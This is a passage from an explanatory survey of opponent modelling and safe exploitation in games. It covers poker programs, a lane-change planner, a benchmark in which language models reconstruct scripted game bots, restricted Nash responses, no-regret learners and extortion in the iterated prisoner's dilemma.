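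When an adversary probes an opponent instead of playing its best move on current beliefs, it gives up the difference in expected value. The poker program described in the first section bluffs more often after its opponent has folded twice. To test for this habit, an adversary would have to fold two hands on purpose. Folding at once loses an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand in two-player no-limit hold'em, so each test would lose about 1.5. If exploiting the habit earned an extra 0.05 big blinds a hand, the adversary would need 30 more hands to recover the loss from one test. Luck also affects how often the program bluffs, so the adversary would probably need many tests, which would not be worthwhile in a short match.

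A player can manage this tradeoff by assigning a value to information. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) considers a leader that moves first and a follower whose costs the leader doesn't fully know. The leader chooses its action by combining expected cost with a weighted bonus for Fisher information, which measures how precisely the unknown costs could be estimated from the follower's response. If the bonus is too large, the leader wastes moves gathering information.

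Seeking information can also make an agent perform worse. In *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), agents with only a partial view of the game planned paths against each other. Planning to gather information helped agents do better on their own objectives in every case except one, the evader in hide-and-seek, which did worse. The paper's explanation is that good evasion was too complex for the planner's limited memory and six-step horizon.

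Another risk is that the opponent notices it is being tested, or works out from a sudden change in play that its weakness has been found. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that the best use of an opponent model may therefore be to wait for a bigger opportunity.

### Testing other drivers before a lane change

Dai, Bae and Isele (2023), in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, built probing into a planner for automated lane changes. The automated car starts from rest, 100 metres behind a stopped vehicle, and has to merge into a lane of slow traffic before reaching that vehicle. The planner uses the quantal level-k model for each nearby driver. A level-0 driver treats all other vehicles as stationary obstacles, a level-1 driver expects others to be at level 0, and a level-2 driver expects others to be at level 1. Each driver's level and rationality coefficient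 are unknown, so the planner keeps probabilities for both.

At each step the car can accelerate, brake, hold its speed, change lanes, or move half a metre towards the other lane to show that it wants to merge. The planner simulates many sequences of its own actions and the other drivers' replies, up to four steps ahead. After each simulated reply it updates its beliefs and adds a bonus to the reward,

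$$r + \phi \sum_i \big(H(b_i) - H(b_i')\big),$$

where $b_i$ and $b_i'$ are its beliefs about driver $i$ before and after, $\phi$ is the weight on information, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the rock-paper-scissors example, ten throws reduced the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.76. The half-metre move suits this planner well because an accommodating driver and an aggressive one are likely to respond to it differently, and it also brings the car closer to where it wants to be.

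Dai and colleagues first tested the planner in simulation on drivers that followed the level-k model. With one other driver, the planner gave the correct level a probability above one half in 85 to 87.5% of runs with the information bonus and in about 81% without it. With only two levels to distinguish, guessing would have been right about half the time.

They then tested lane changes among cars with a different script. These cars kept a target speed and a gap to the car in front, and in half the runs they yielded when the automated car came close. The third planner in the table, NNMPC, predicts other cars' paths with a neural network but doesn't test how they respond. Each entry gives the average time to merge and the share of 50 runs that ended in a collision.

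| Planner | 1 other car | 2 other cars | 6 other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k with information bonus | 5.5 s, 2% | 7.5 s, 4% | 10.2 s, 8% |
| Level-k without bonus | 7.0 s, 6% | 9.0 s, 12% | 12.6 s, 12% |
| NNMPC | 20.1 s, 0% | 24.7 s, 2% | 31.5 s, 4% |

The bonus made merging faster in all three settings. Runs with the bonus also had fewer collisions, 7 in 150 compared with 15 without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Dai and colleagues think the planner does worse without the bonus because it estimates the other drivers' levels less accurately. That is hard to check, because the cars in this test followed another script and had no correct level to estimate. The bonus may instead have made the car edge over more often, which would help whenever the other cars yielded.

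An 8% collision rate is far too high for a real road, and NNMPC crashed less often by waiting for gaps. The tests also included no human drivers, who may react to a car edging towards them in ways that neither script includes. Other road users can also mislead this kind of planner by faking an intention.

### Recovering the program itself

Types, goals and levels restrict what the adversary can discover. A scripted opponent is a program, so an adversary could try to write a copy of it from its behaviour. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models this task in *RevengeBench*.

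The benchmark has 75 hidden target programs, 15 in each of five games: BattleSnake, the territory game Halite, poker, the tank game RoboCode, and RobotRumble, in which each side commands a squad of robots. Language models wrote these programs for earlier tournaments, and most are 50 to 450 lines long. The learner edits its copy of a target over five rounds of up to 30 steps each. In each round, it receives records of the target playing 20 other programs, and it may write up to five probe opponents for the target to play against.

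Rahmani and colleagues score a copy by running it on situations from new games played by the target and measuring how far its actions are from the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1. In BattleSnake, the distance is 0 if the moves match and 1 if they don't. In poker, betting 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error and folding as a complete one. The score is $1 - D_{\min}/D_0$, where $D_0$ is the average distance for the simple program that every learner starts with and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest average the learner reaches in any round. This is the fraction of the initial distance that the learner has closed.

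The scores ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. In BattleSnake, GPT-5's copies chose a different move from the target about 15% of the time. In one match, GPT-5 inferred that the target avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food, and chose vertical moves to break ties. A program's strength had almost no effect on how hard it was to copy, although all the targets were among the better players in their games. The scores count the best of five rounds, and depending on the model, 16 to 55% of the final copies were worse than an earlier version.

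These figures depend on the learner's tools and how much it reasons. GPT-5.5 reached 83% when Rahmani and colleagues gave it better coding tools and told it to reason at length, so newer models may well do even better.

To test whether probing helps, Rahmani and colleagues ran four of the models with and without it. They report that it helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but their table of averages shows five combinations in which it made the copies worse, so the true count may be 15. The average improvement was only 0.013 on the distance scale. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most, 0.052, GPT-5 gained 0.013, and the two weaker models gained almost nothing. GPT-5 designed cautious opponents that would survive long enough to reveal how the target behaved in many situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Each model played each target only once, and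 scores in three of the five games varied a lot between repeated runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

An adversary that already has a library of similar programs may do better to search it than to write a copy, which is a reason to keep lists of types. As a comparison that involved no learning, Rahmani and colleagues drew five other programs at random from the same game and took the one closest to the target. In most games this did much worse than the language models, but in RoboCode it came within 0.10 of the target on average, closer than three of the four models did with or without probing.

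### From a copy to a win

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether a copy helps an adversary win. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the targets, drawn from every game except poker. The models worked either blind, with the recovered copy, or with the target's true source code. Every model's win rate was lowest blind, higher with the copy, and highest with the true code. GPT-5 gained little from either because it already played well blind.

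The 20 targets were the ones that the learners had copied best, so the result doesn't show that an average copy is useful. But the models were instructed to write robust programs and avoid fragile exploits. An adversary trying only to beat one frozen opponent would ignore that advice and might win more. Rahmani and colleagues also found that models gained most from the code on targets they did badly against when blind. This is partly because the gain is the win rate with the code minus the blind win rate, so an unlucky blind run makes the gain larger.

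The size of the experiment is unclear. The main text gives 540 tournament runs and the appendix gives 720, but five models, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions should make 900. Both give a total of about 81,000 games, which fits 540 runs of 150 games each.

Even a copy that matches every observed action may be wrong elsewhere. The two versions of the guard described earlier, a state machine that gives up a chase at 15 metres and a behaviour tree that gives up at 10, look identical to anyone who stays within 10 metres. A player who had copied the state machine but faced the behaviour tree might try to lure the guard away from a distance of 12 metres, and would find that it had gone home. Rahmani and colleagues scored copies on games against ordinary opponents, but an adversary looking for a weakness will try to create unusual situations, where nobody has checked the copy. Their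 targets were also easier to copy than they might have been, because none of them changed between matches, concealed its strategy or reacted to being probed.

### Prediction and profit

According to Nashed and Zilberstein, nearly all research on opponent modelling assumes that better predictions lead to better results, and few studies test this assumption. The perfect tic-tac-toe program and the equilibrium player at rock-paper-scissors are counterexamples, since even an exact model of either doesn't help a player beat it.

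An agent can also improve its results without predicting well. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models played a game in which two players each choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. The hardest opponent used in training, ToM2, follows a fixed algorithm that models how its opponent learns. As seeker against ToM2, the small model Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.5 points per 50-round match before extra training and gained an average of 2.3 after training on examples of good moves.

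Xie and colleagues also trained a version that wrote down a prediction before each move, and it too earned more than before. But its confidence in the opponent's next action had a mean squared error of 0.131 against the true probability, worse than the 0.052 from always answering 50%. This check covered only six short matches. Higher earnings don't require accurate predictions in this game, because a player who chooses at random breaks even. A model that was losing heavily could therefore recover most of its losses by becoming less predictable, without learning anything about its opponent.

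With the larger model, GPT-5.4, Xie and colleagues could separate the ability to form a good opponent model from the ability to use one. When they told it what the opponent currently believed, it chose the best reply in 96% of 54 decisions, up from 67%. Asking it to work out those beliefs itself didn't reliably improve its predictions, and its estimates of them were, on average, further from the truth than a constant guess.

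## Exploiting an opponent while limiting one's own losses

The best response to a model of an opponent does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong or out of date, and it can be extreme even when the opponent's weakness is tiny. Against an opponent that throws rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, the best response is to always play paper. This earns 0.01 points a round on average, but loses 1 point a round if the opponent switches to always playing scissors.

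Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested how strategies designed to exploit one program performed against others in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven programs, they typically recorded 5 million hands, counted how often the program took each action in a simplified version of the game, and computed a best response to those frequencies. The response to a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets a hand from it. A small bet is the fixed bet of the first two rounds, and a player that folds every hand loses 0.75 small bets a hand. Against another weak program, A80, the same response lost 0.70 a hand, almost as much as folding every time. A60 lost 0.09 a hand to a near-equilibrium program but beat all six of the responses designed for other programs.

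### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise for a player that has a model but only partly trusts it. Suppose the player has studied an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. It can assume that the opponent follows the model with probability $p = 0.75$ on each hand and otherwise plays however it likes, including in the way that hurts the player most. The player's side of a Nash equilibrium of this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. In a two-player zero-sum game it is the policy $x$ that maximises

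$$p\,u(x, m) + (1-p)\min_y u(x, y),$$

where $m$ is the model, $y$ is any policy the opponent might choose, and $u$ is the player's average payoff. The second term contains the game value minus the exploitability of $x$, so the formula weighs winnings against the model against the player's own exploitability.

No policy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. If one did, it would score higher in the formula, and the restricted Nash response would not be the maximum.

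For the rock-heavy player, who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the solution takes only three forms:

| Trust in the model | Response | Average gain if the model is right | Average loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ below 2/3 | Equilibrium, 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| $p$ between 2/3 and 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| $p$ above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

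The middle response scores $p/6 - (1-p)/3$, which exceeds the equilibrium's score of zero once $p$ passes 2/3. Always playing paper scores $p/4 - (1-p)$, which exceeds the middle response's score once $p$ passes 8/9. Against the opponent that throws rock only 34% of the time, the player should keep playing the equilibrium strategy until $p$ exceeds 98%.

A simpler way to hedge is to play the equilibrium two-thirds of the time and always-paper the remaining third. This blend also risks 1/3 a round, but it gains only 1/12, half as much as the restricted response. The blend still throws scissors in two rounds out of nine, and scissors is the worst throw against someone who favours rock. The restricted response never throws scissors and throws paper instead. Moving from the restricted response to always-paper triples the risk but adds only 1/12 to the gain, because it replaces rock, which does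 better than scissors against this opponent.

Some games, such as matching pennies, don't allow this saving because each player has only two actions, so there is no third one to drop. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* analyzes this game, which is the seeker-and-hider game from the previous section played with heads and tails. Suppose the seeker predicts heads and shows heads with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$. If the prediction is right, it earns $\lambda$ instead of a possible 1, a shortfall of $1-\lambda$. If the opponent always shows tails, it earns $-\lambda$ instead of a possible 1, a shortfall of $1+\lambda$. The two shortfalls add up to 2 for every $\lambda$, and the paper proves that no policy can improve on this.

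Johanson and colleagues computed restricted responses to the same seven hold'em programs, choosing $p$ each time so that the response's exploitability was about 0.1 small bets a hand. They then played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program called CFR5. The table gives results for three of the targets, in small bets a hand. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

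| Target | Response | Against the target | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | +0.137 | −0.129 | −0.231 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted | +0.085 | +0.043 | −0.023 |
| A60 | Best response | +2.170 | −0.142 | −0.701 |
| A60 | Restricted | +0.582 | +0.078 | −0.045 |
| S1399 | Best response | +0.118 | −0.011 | −0.109 |
| S1399 | Restricted | +0.112 | +0.058 | −0.024 |

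S1399 and S1239 came from the same training procedure stopped at different points, so playing responses to S1399 against S1239 tests how well the method works with an outdated model. The best response to S1399 won 0.075 a hand from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 won. The restricted response to S1399 won 0.105 a hand from S1239, 0.006 less than the restricted response built for S1239.

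Against opponents it was not designed to exploit, a restricted response can still win less than a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone. CFR5, a strategy of the second kind, averaged +0.056 over the same eight opponents. The restricted response to A60 had a higher average, but only because of its large win over A60. Against the other seven it averaged less than 0.01, while CFR5 averaged 0.05.

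A player can reduce this loss by choosing among several responses during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave one player four restricted responses and another four best responses, and let a standard learning algorithm choose among each player's responses over matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that nobody had modelled, the player with restricted responses won more than CFR5 did, while the one with best responses did badly.

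The cap on losses in these experiments holds only in the simplified game, which treats many different hands as identical. Johanson and colleagues note that a response's exploitability may differ in full hold'em, where an adversary that distinguishes those hands could find more to exploit.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response limits the loss in each round, but a loss of 1/3 per round still adds up over a long match. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) limit the total loss instead. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), researchers had conjectured that a player could not exploit an opponent without risking the game value. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that a player sometimes can, by risking only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes.

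They call these mistakes *gifts*. A gift costs the opponent something even against equilibrium play, and the player keeps a running account $k$ of what it has received. One such rule starts the account at zero and updates it after each round:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(x_t, a_t) - v.$$

Here $x_t$ is the player's policy, $a_t$ is the opponent's action, and $v$ is the game value. In each round the player may use any policy whose exploitability is at most $k_t$, so no round can bring the account below zero. The account equals the player's total expected winnings above the game value, so the player averages at least the game value over the whole match, even against an opponent that knows the player's method.

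Ordinary rock-paper-scissors contains no gifts, because every throw breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy. The account therefore stays at zero, and the player may never exploit anyone, including the rock-heavy player. If failing to throw in time loses the round, however, the opponent's first late throw raises the account to 1, and the player can then throw rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3. After that, the account rises by 2/3 when the opponent throws rock and falls by 1/3 when the opponent throws paper or scissors. Against the rock-heavy player, it grows by 1/6 a round on average. If that opponent is never late again, there is about a 24% chance that the account eventually runs out, in which case the player returns to the equilibrium having lost only the point gained from the late throw.

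The account has to use the average payoff of the player's policy against the opponent's action, rather than the result of the round. An equilibrium player wins a third of its rounds by luck. If a lucky win counted as a gift, the player might risk the point by playing paper in the next round, and an opponent who expected this would play scissors and win it back. The opponent would break even on average in the lucky round and gain in the next one.

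The guarantee also requires a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy the player can compute, and enough information to value the opponent's mistakes. The last is difficult in poker because folded cards usually stay hidden. Folding the best possible hand is a large mistake, but a cautious player can count only the smallest amount the opponent could have given away with any hand it might have held. With more players, or in a general-sum game, there may be no game value to protect. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) suggests assuming that each opponent follows its model with some probability and otherwise plays a best response. This extends the idea behind restricted Nash response to such games, but does not guarantee the player a game value.

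### Checking a policy before playing it

A player can give itself a fixed loss allowance for every hand instead of keeping an account. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies this method to poker, both for hands played to gather information and for attempts at exploitation. Each policy the player uses must guarantee a result no worse than its reference policy's guarantee minus the allowance. This limit holds even if the player's model of the opponent is wrong, though the player may then miss a chance to exploit the opponent.

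Li and Huang enforce a similar limit by measuring the exploitability of each new policy before the player uses it. Their method, *confidence-scheduled restricted responses*, starts from near-equilibrium play and tests the opponent for habits. In Leduc poker, a research game with a six-card deck, it sorts the opponent's decisions into 12 groups by the stage of the hand, the strength of the cards, and whether the opponent faces a raise. It counts a deviation as a habit only when the statistical evidence puts an action's frequency more than 10 percentage points from its equilibrium frequency. Under Li and Huang's assumptions, the chance of any false alarm in a match against a fixed opponent is at most 5%.

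The player then builds a cautious model, which includes only the smallest deviation consistent with the evidence, and computes a restricted response to it. This version of the restricted response mixes the model with free play at every decision rather than once a hand. Before using the response, the player searches the entire game for the best reply to it. If that reply would win more than 0.15 chips a hand above the game value, the player discards the response and tries a smaller $p$. Otherwise, the player may try a larger $p$. The player repeats this process at six points in an 800-hand match.

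Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents, with ten matches against each. Half played an equilibrium strategy except for one or two glaring blunders, and the other half deviated slightly from it at every decision. The gains in the table are average chips per hand over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true policy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
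| Best response to the model on half the hands, equilibrium on the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Confidence-scheduled responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium until test bets prove profitable, then a best response to the model | 0.034 | Not reported |

The scheduled method won about 18% of what a player with perfect knowledge could have won, and it profited from 13 of the 24 opponents. Li and Huang emphasise that it gained 6.2 times as much as the last method in the table, which never switched to a full best response against any of the 12 slightly deviating opponents. Fixing $p$ at 0.5 did nearly as well, so adjusting $p$ during the match made little difference here. The check matters more because nobody knows in advance which fixed $p$ will be safe. On a subset of six opponents, fixing $p$ at 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248,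 well over the limit.

The method missed most of the available winnings because it had too little evidence. An 800-hand match gave between 40 and 155 observations for each group of decisions, but it takes around a thousand to confirm that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%. With a detector better suited to long matches, the method acted against 1 of the 12 slightly deviating opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. Large mistakes can be just as hard to confirm if they are rare. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips a hand. They made them only in a situation that rarely came up, and the method won nothing from them in 800 hands.

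The check also requires a game small enough to search completely. It took 3 milliseconds in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute each response, but full Texas hold'em is far too large. Using an approximate best response instead would not preserve the guarantee, because a limited search can miss the most damaging reply.

### Learning to exploit from experience

A neural network can learn to adapt to an opponent without an explicit model or a cap on its losses. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a network to play poker with access to a record of every earlier hand against the current opponent. One part of the network condenses each past hand into a list of numbers, another combines these lists into a description of the session, and the network chooses an action based on that description and the current cards and bets. During training it played strong earlier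 versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and scripted players with obvious faults, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent in Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker, a smaller game with three cards and a single bet. For each hand-written opponent, they also computed a ceiling, the most that a best response could win from it. The shares below are calculated for each group of opponents by dividing the agent's average winnings by the average ceiling, counting a chip as equal to a big blind because the paper uses them interchangeably.

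| Game and opponents | Share of the ceiling | Same agent with past hands hidden | Equilibrium player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, used in training | 94% | 22% | 19% |
| Kuhn, new | 49% | 15% | 19% |
| Leduc, used in training | 72% | 35% | 27% |
| Leduc, new | 60% | 27% | 28% |

The share for new Kuhn opponents is probably too high. One of them alternates between two styles every 50 hands, and its listed ceiling is 0.333 chips a hand. A player that used the best response to whichever style was in play would average 0.625 chips a hand, and using that figure as the ceiling would reduce the share to about 41%.

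These results are relevant to whether information about an opponent improves an agent's winnings, not just its predictions. Borghetti (2008), in *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments*, argued for measuring the two separately and developed a score for predictions that doesn't depend on how well the agent plays. AlphaExploitem makes no explicit predictions to score, but hiding past hands from it shows how much using them adds to its winnings, which fell by about half in Leduc and by more in Kuhn.

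Murgoci and colleagues call this drop a lower bound on the value of the history, partly because the agent without the history still won more than an equilibrium player in Leduc. Their figures support that only for the opponents used in training. Against new opponents, the agent without the history won 0.52 a hand, slightly less than the equilibrium player's 0.53. The drop could also overstate the history's value, because the agent had learned to rely on that input and hiding it may have harmed the agent in other ways. A fairer comparison is with a network that trained against the same opponents but never had access to past hands. AlphaExploitem also did better than that network against every hand-written opponent in both games, so the history does seem to have improved its results.

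The evidence that AlphaExploitem limits its own losses is much thinner. It came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it hadn't sacrificed sound play. This is a weak test because an equilibrium player doesn't try to exploit its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Finding out how much AlphaExploitem could lose would require training an adversary against it, preferably one that could manipulate the record of past hands.

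### Opponents that feign a weakness

An opponent might play badly on purpose and then switch strategy once the player has adapted. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) distinguishes this danger from modelling errors that involve no deception, and notes that most earlier methods handle only one of the two well. An error without deception may do little harm. For example, a player who mistakes the opponent that repeats rock, paper, rock, scissors for the rock-heavy one still wins an average of 1/4 per round. A deceptive opponent chooses its real policy to do as much damage as possible.

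An opponent can even deceive a player without losing points on average. Suppose the player throws the equilibrium mixture for 100 rounds while it counts the opponent's throws. The opponent's average score is zero whatever it throws, so it can imitate the rock-heavy player throughout. If the player then moves to always-paper and takes 20 rounds to notice that the opponent has switched to scissors, the player loses 20 points. With the restricted response of rock 1/3 and paper 2/3, it would lose about 7. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method would lose nothing, because its account would still be empty, but it would also win nothing from a genuine rock-heavy player.

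If the player starts exploiting the false weakness before the deceiver switches, the deceiver loses on average until it switches. The restricted response wins 1/6 a round during the pretence and loses at most 1/3 a round afterwards, so the deceiver gains overall only if the player takes more than half as long to notice the switch as it spent exploiting the false weakness. Always-paper wins 1/4 a round and then loses 1, so the deceiver gains overall if the player takes more than a quarter as long.

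Li and Huang tested their method against this kind of deception in Leduc. The opponent first showed a strong but diffuse weakness, then switched to the best response once the player had begun to exploit it. The player lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the match. Without the limit on exploitability, the same player lost 1.25 chips a hand, or about 1,000 chips over 800 hands. Another opponent, which computed a new best response every time the player changed its policy, won 1.79 chips a hand from the version without the limit.

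Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands across three games against opponents that changed their play, and the player's expected loss never exceeded its limit by more than a small numerical tolerance. This is a useful test of the software but adds little support for the method, because the limit follows mathematically from an exact check. The losses in Leduc were small partly because the policies' exploitability never rose above 0.069 in those tests. The guarantee allows a loss of 0.15 chips a hand, so an opponent that could keep the player at that limit could win 120 chips over 800 hands.

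A player can prevent this by changing the allowance as the match goes on. *Safe Equilibrium* notes that adjusting the accepted exploitability can keep a player safe over a repeated two-player zero-sum game, and Ganzfried and Sandholm's account is one way to do so. A deceiver would then have to give something away before it could win anything, and on average it could never win back more than it had given. But the player would have to leave alone any weakness that loses nothing against equilibrium play, unless the opponent also made mistakes that do lose against it.

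## Exploiting opponents that react or keep learning

An opponent that learns during a match can still be predictable, like the poker program that bluffs more after the other player folds twice. Anyone who knows its learning algorithm and has the record of play can calculate how it will choose its next action.

### Win-stay-lose-shift and follow-the-leader

In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) study several rules of this kind. A *win-stay-lose-shift* player repeats its action after a win and moves to the next action in a fixed order after a loss. A *follow-the-leader* player chooses the action that would have earned the most against everything its opponent has played so far.

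Suppose that both players begin rock-paper-scissors with rock. The first shifts in the order rock, paper, scissors, and the second picks rock when all three actions are tied. An adversary that knows everything except the opening throw might play as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Rock | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper |
| Adversary | Scissors | Paper | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
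| Follow-the-leader | Rock | Rock | Scissors | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Adversary | Scissors | Paper | Rock | Paper | Rock | Scissors |

The adversary loses the first round of each match and wins all the others. For example, by round 3 of the second match, the adversary has thrown scissors and paper once each. Against those two throws, rock would have broken even, paper would have lost a point and scissors would have gained one. The opponent therefore throws scissors, and the adversary beats it with rock.

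From round 2 onwards, the win-stay-lose-shift player throws rock, paper and scissors equally often, so an adversary that only counted throws would mistake it for an equilibrium player. That adversary would also be exploitable, because counting throws and playing the best response to the totals would make it a follow-the-leader player.

Real people are less regular. Blum and Dutz cite experiments in which rock-paper-scissors players were more likely to repeat a throw after winning and to move to the next throw in the sequence after losing. An adversary could exploit this tendency but wouldn't win nearly every round.

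An adversary may not need to know the rules of a game to exploit a deterministic player. In Blum and Dutz's setting, the adversary sees the opponent's actions but never learns who won, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The opponent knows the rules, so the adversary can infer them from its choices. The easiest opponent to exploit always plays something that beats the adversary's last action. With $n$ actions, the adversary plays each one once, notes the replies, and wins every round after the first $n+1$. Against a win-stay-lose-shift player that treats ties as losses, Blum and Dutz's method leaves at most $2n^2 - 2n + 1$ rounds unwon, which is 13 for a game with three actions. Follow-the-leader takes longer to exploit because the adversary has to repeat each action until it outweighs everything played before, and the bound grows exponentially with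 $n$.

Predicting the opponent isn't enough to exploit it in this setting. A player that always chooses the same action is perfectly predictable, but an adversary can't learn from its play what beats that action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that makes the best reply to the last throw behaves exactly like one that makes the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed. An adversary that can't rule out either case can't guarantee itself an average above zero.

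### Learners with no regret

A learner's *regret* is what its best single action would have earned against the same opposing play, minus what the learner earned. If the adversary keeps repeating rounds 4 to 6 of the second match, it throws each action equally often, so any single action would break even. Follow-the-leader loses every round, so after 300 rounds its regret is 300.

A *no-regret learner* keeps this figure small relative to the length of the match, whatever its opponent does. Formally, if action $i$ would have earned $r_{i,t}$ in round $t$ and the learner chose $i_t$, its expected regret over $T$ rounds,

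$$\max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i_t,t},$$

has to grow more slowly than $T$. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. One such method, multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the total that the action would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a small step size. The leading action is the likeliest choice, but the probabilities move gradually and the adversary can't be sure of the next throw.

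Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a player, which they call the optimiser, can earn if it knows that its opponent is a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimiser could earn in a single game by announcing its policy in advance and letting the opponent best-respond. This value is never less than the optimiser would earn in a Nash equilibrium and is often more.

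In a long enough match against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can get as close as it likes to the Stackelberg value per round. It plays the policy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. A learner that kept choosing anything else would accumulate regret. The proof covers only a single learner, and assumes that the learner has no action that some mixture of its others always matches or beats. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimiser gets less than the Stackelberg value.

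In a zero-sum game, the optimiser can't beat the Stackelberg value by any fixed amount per round. In these games the Stackelberg value equals the game value, so a no-regret learner at rock-paper-scissors breaks even on average in the long run, even against someone who knows its algorithm. The Stackelberg value is also the limit in any game where the learner has only two actions.

With three actions, the optimiser can sometimes earn much more. The game below is Deng and colleagues' example, with 0.1 replacing a small quantity that depends on the learner. The optimiser chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

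| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would reply with Middle. The Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest total so far. During the first half, the learner plays Left and the optimiser earns about zero. By the end of it, Left's total is 50, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −500. After the switch, Left loses its lead within about 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total rises by only 1 a round, so it doesn't catch up with Right until the match is over. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the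 optimiser earns about 900 points.

The learner ends with almost no regret, because it earned about zero and no single action would have earned more. But it would have gained about 450 points by replacing Right with Middle every time. *Swap regret* counts missed gains of this kind, and Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. A known construction turns any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Multiplicative weights lacks this guarantee. It is a *mean-based* learner, which means it rarely chooses an action whose total is far behind, and the optimiser's trick works against all such learners.

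### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a single game should end in mutual defection. When the game repeats indefinitely, players can reward cooperation and punish defection.

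Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can use this to force an unfair division. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the long-run average payoffs of the extorter and its opponent, the extorter can enforce

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

for any factor $\chi$ greater than 1. Whatever the opponent gains over mutual defection, the extorter gains $\chi$ times as much. The extorter needs to remember only the previous round, and the relation holds however long the opponent's memory is.

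For a factor of 3, one suitable policy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after the extorter cooperated alone, 7/26 after it defected alone, and 0 after both defected. Here is how it does against three simple opponents:

| Opponent | Extorter's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
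| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |

An opponent that cares only about its own score does best by always cooperating, even though the extorter defects in 4 out of 11 rounds. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that changed its strategy in small steps to raise its score against an extorter with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they show, the opponent eventually cooperated fully, earning 1.59 to the extorter's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

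The extorter follows a fixed policy and exploits the player that adapts. In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains nothing by helping the other player, so a fixed policy can't extract concessions this way.

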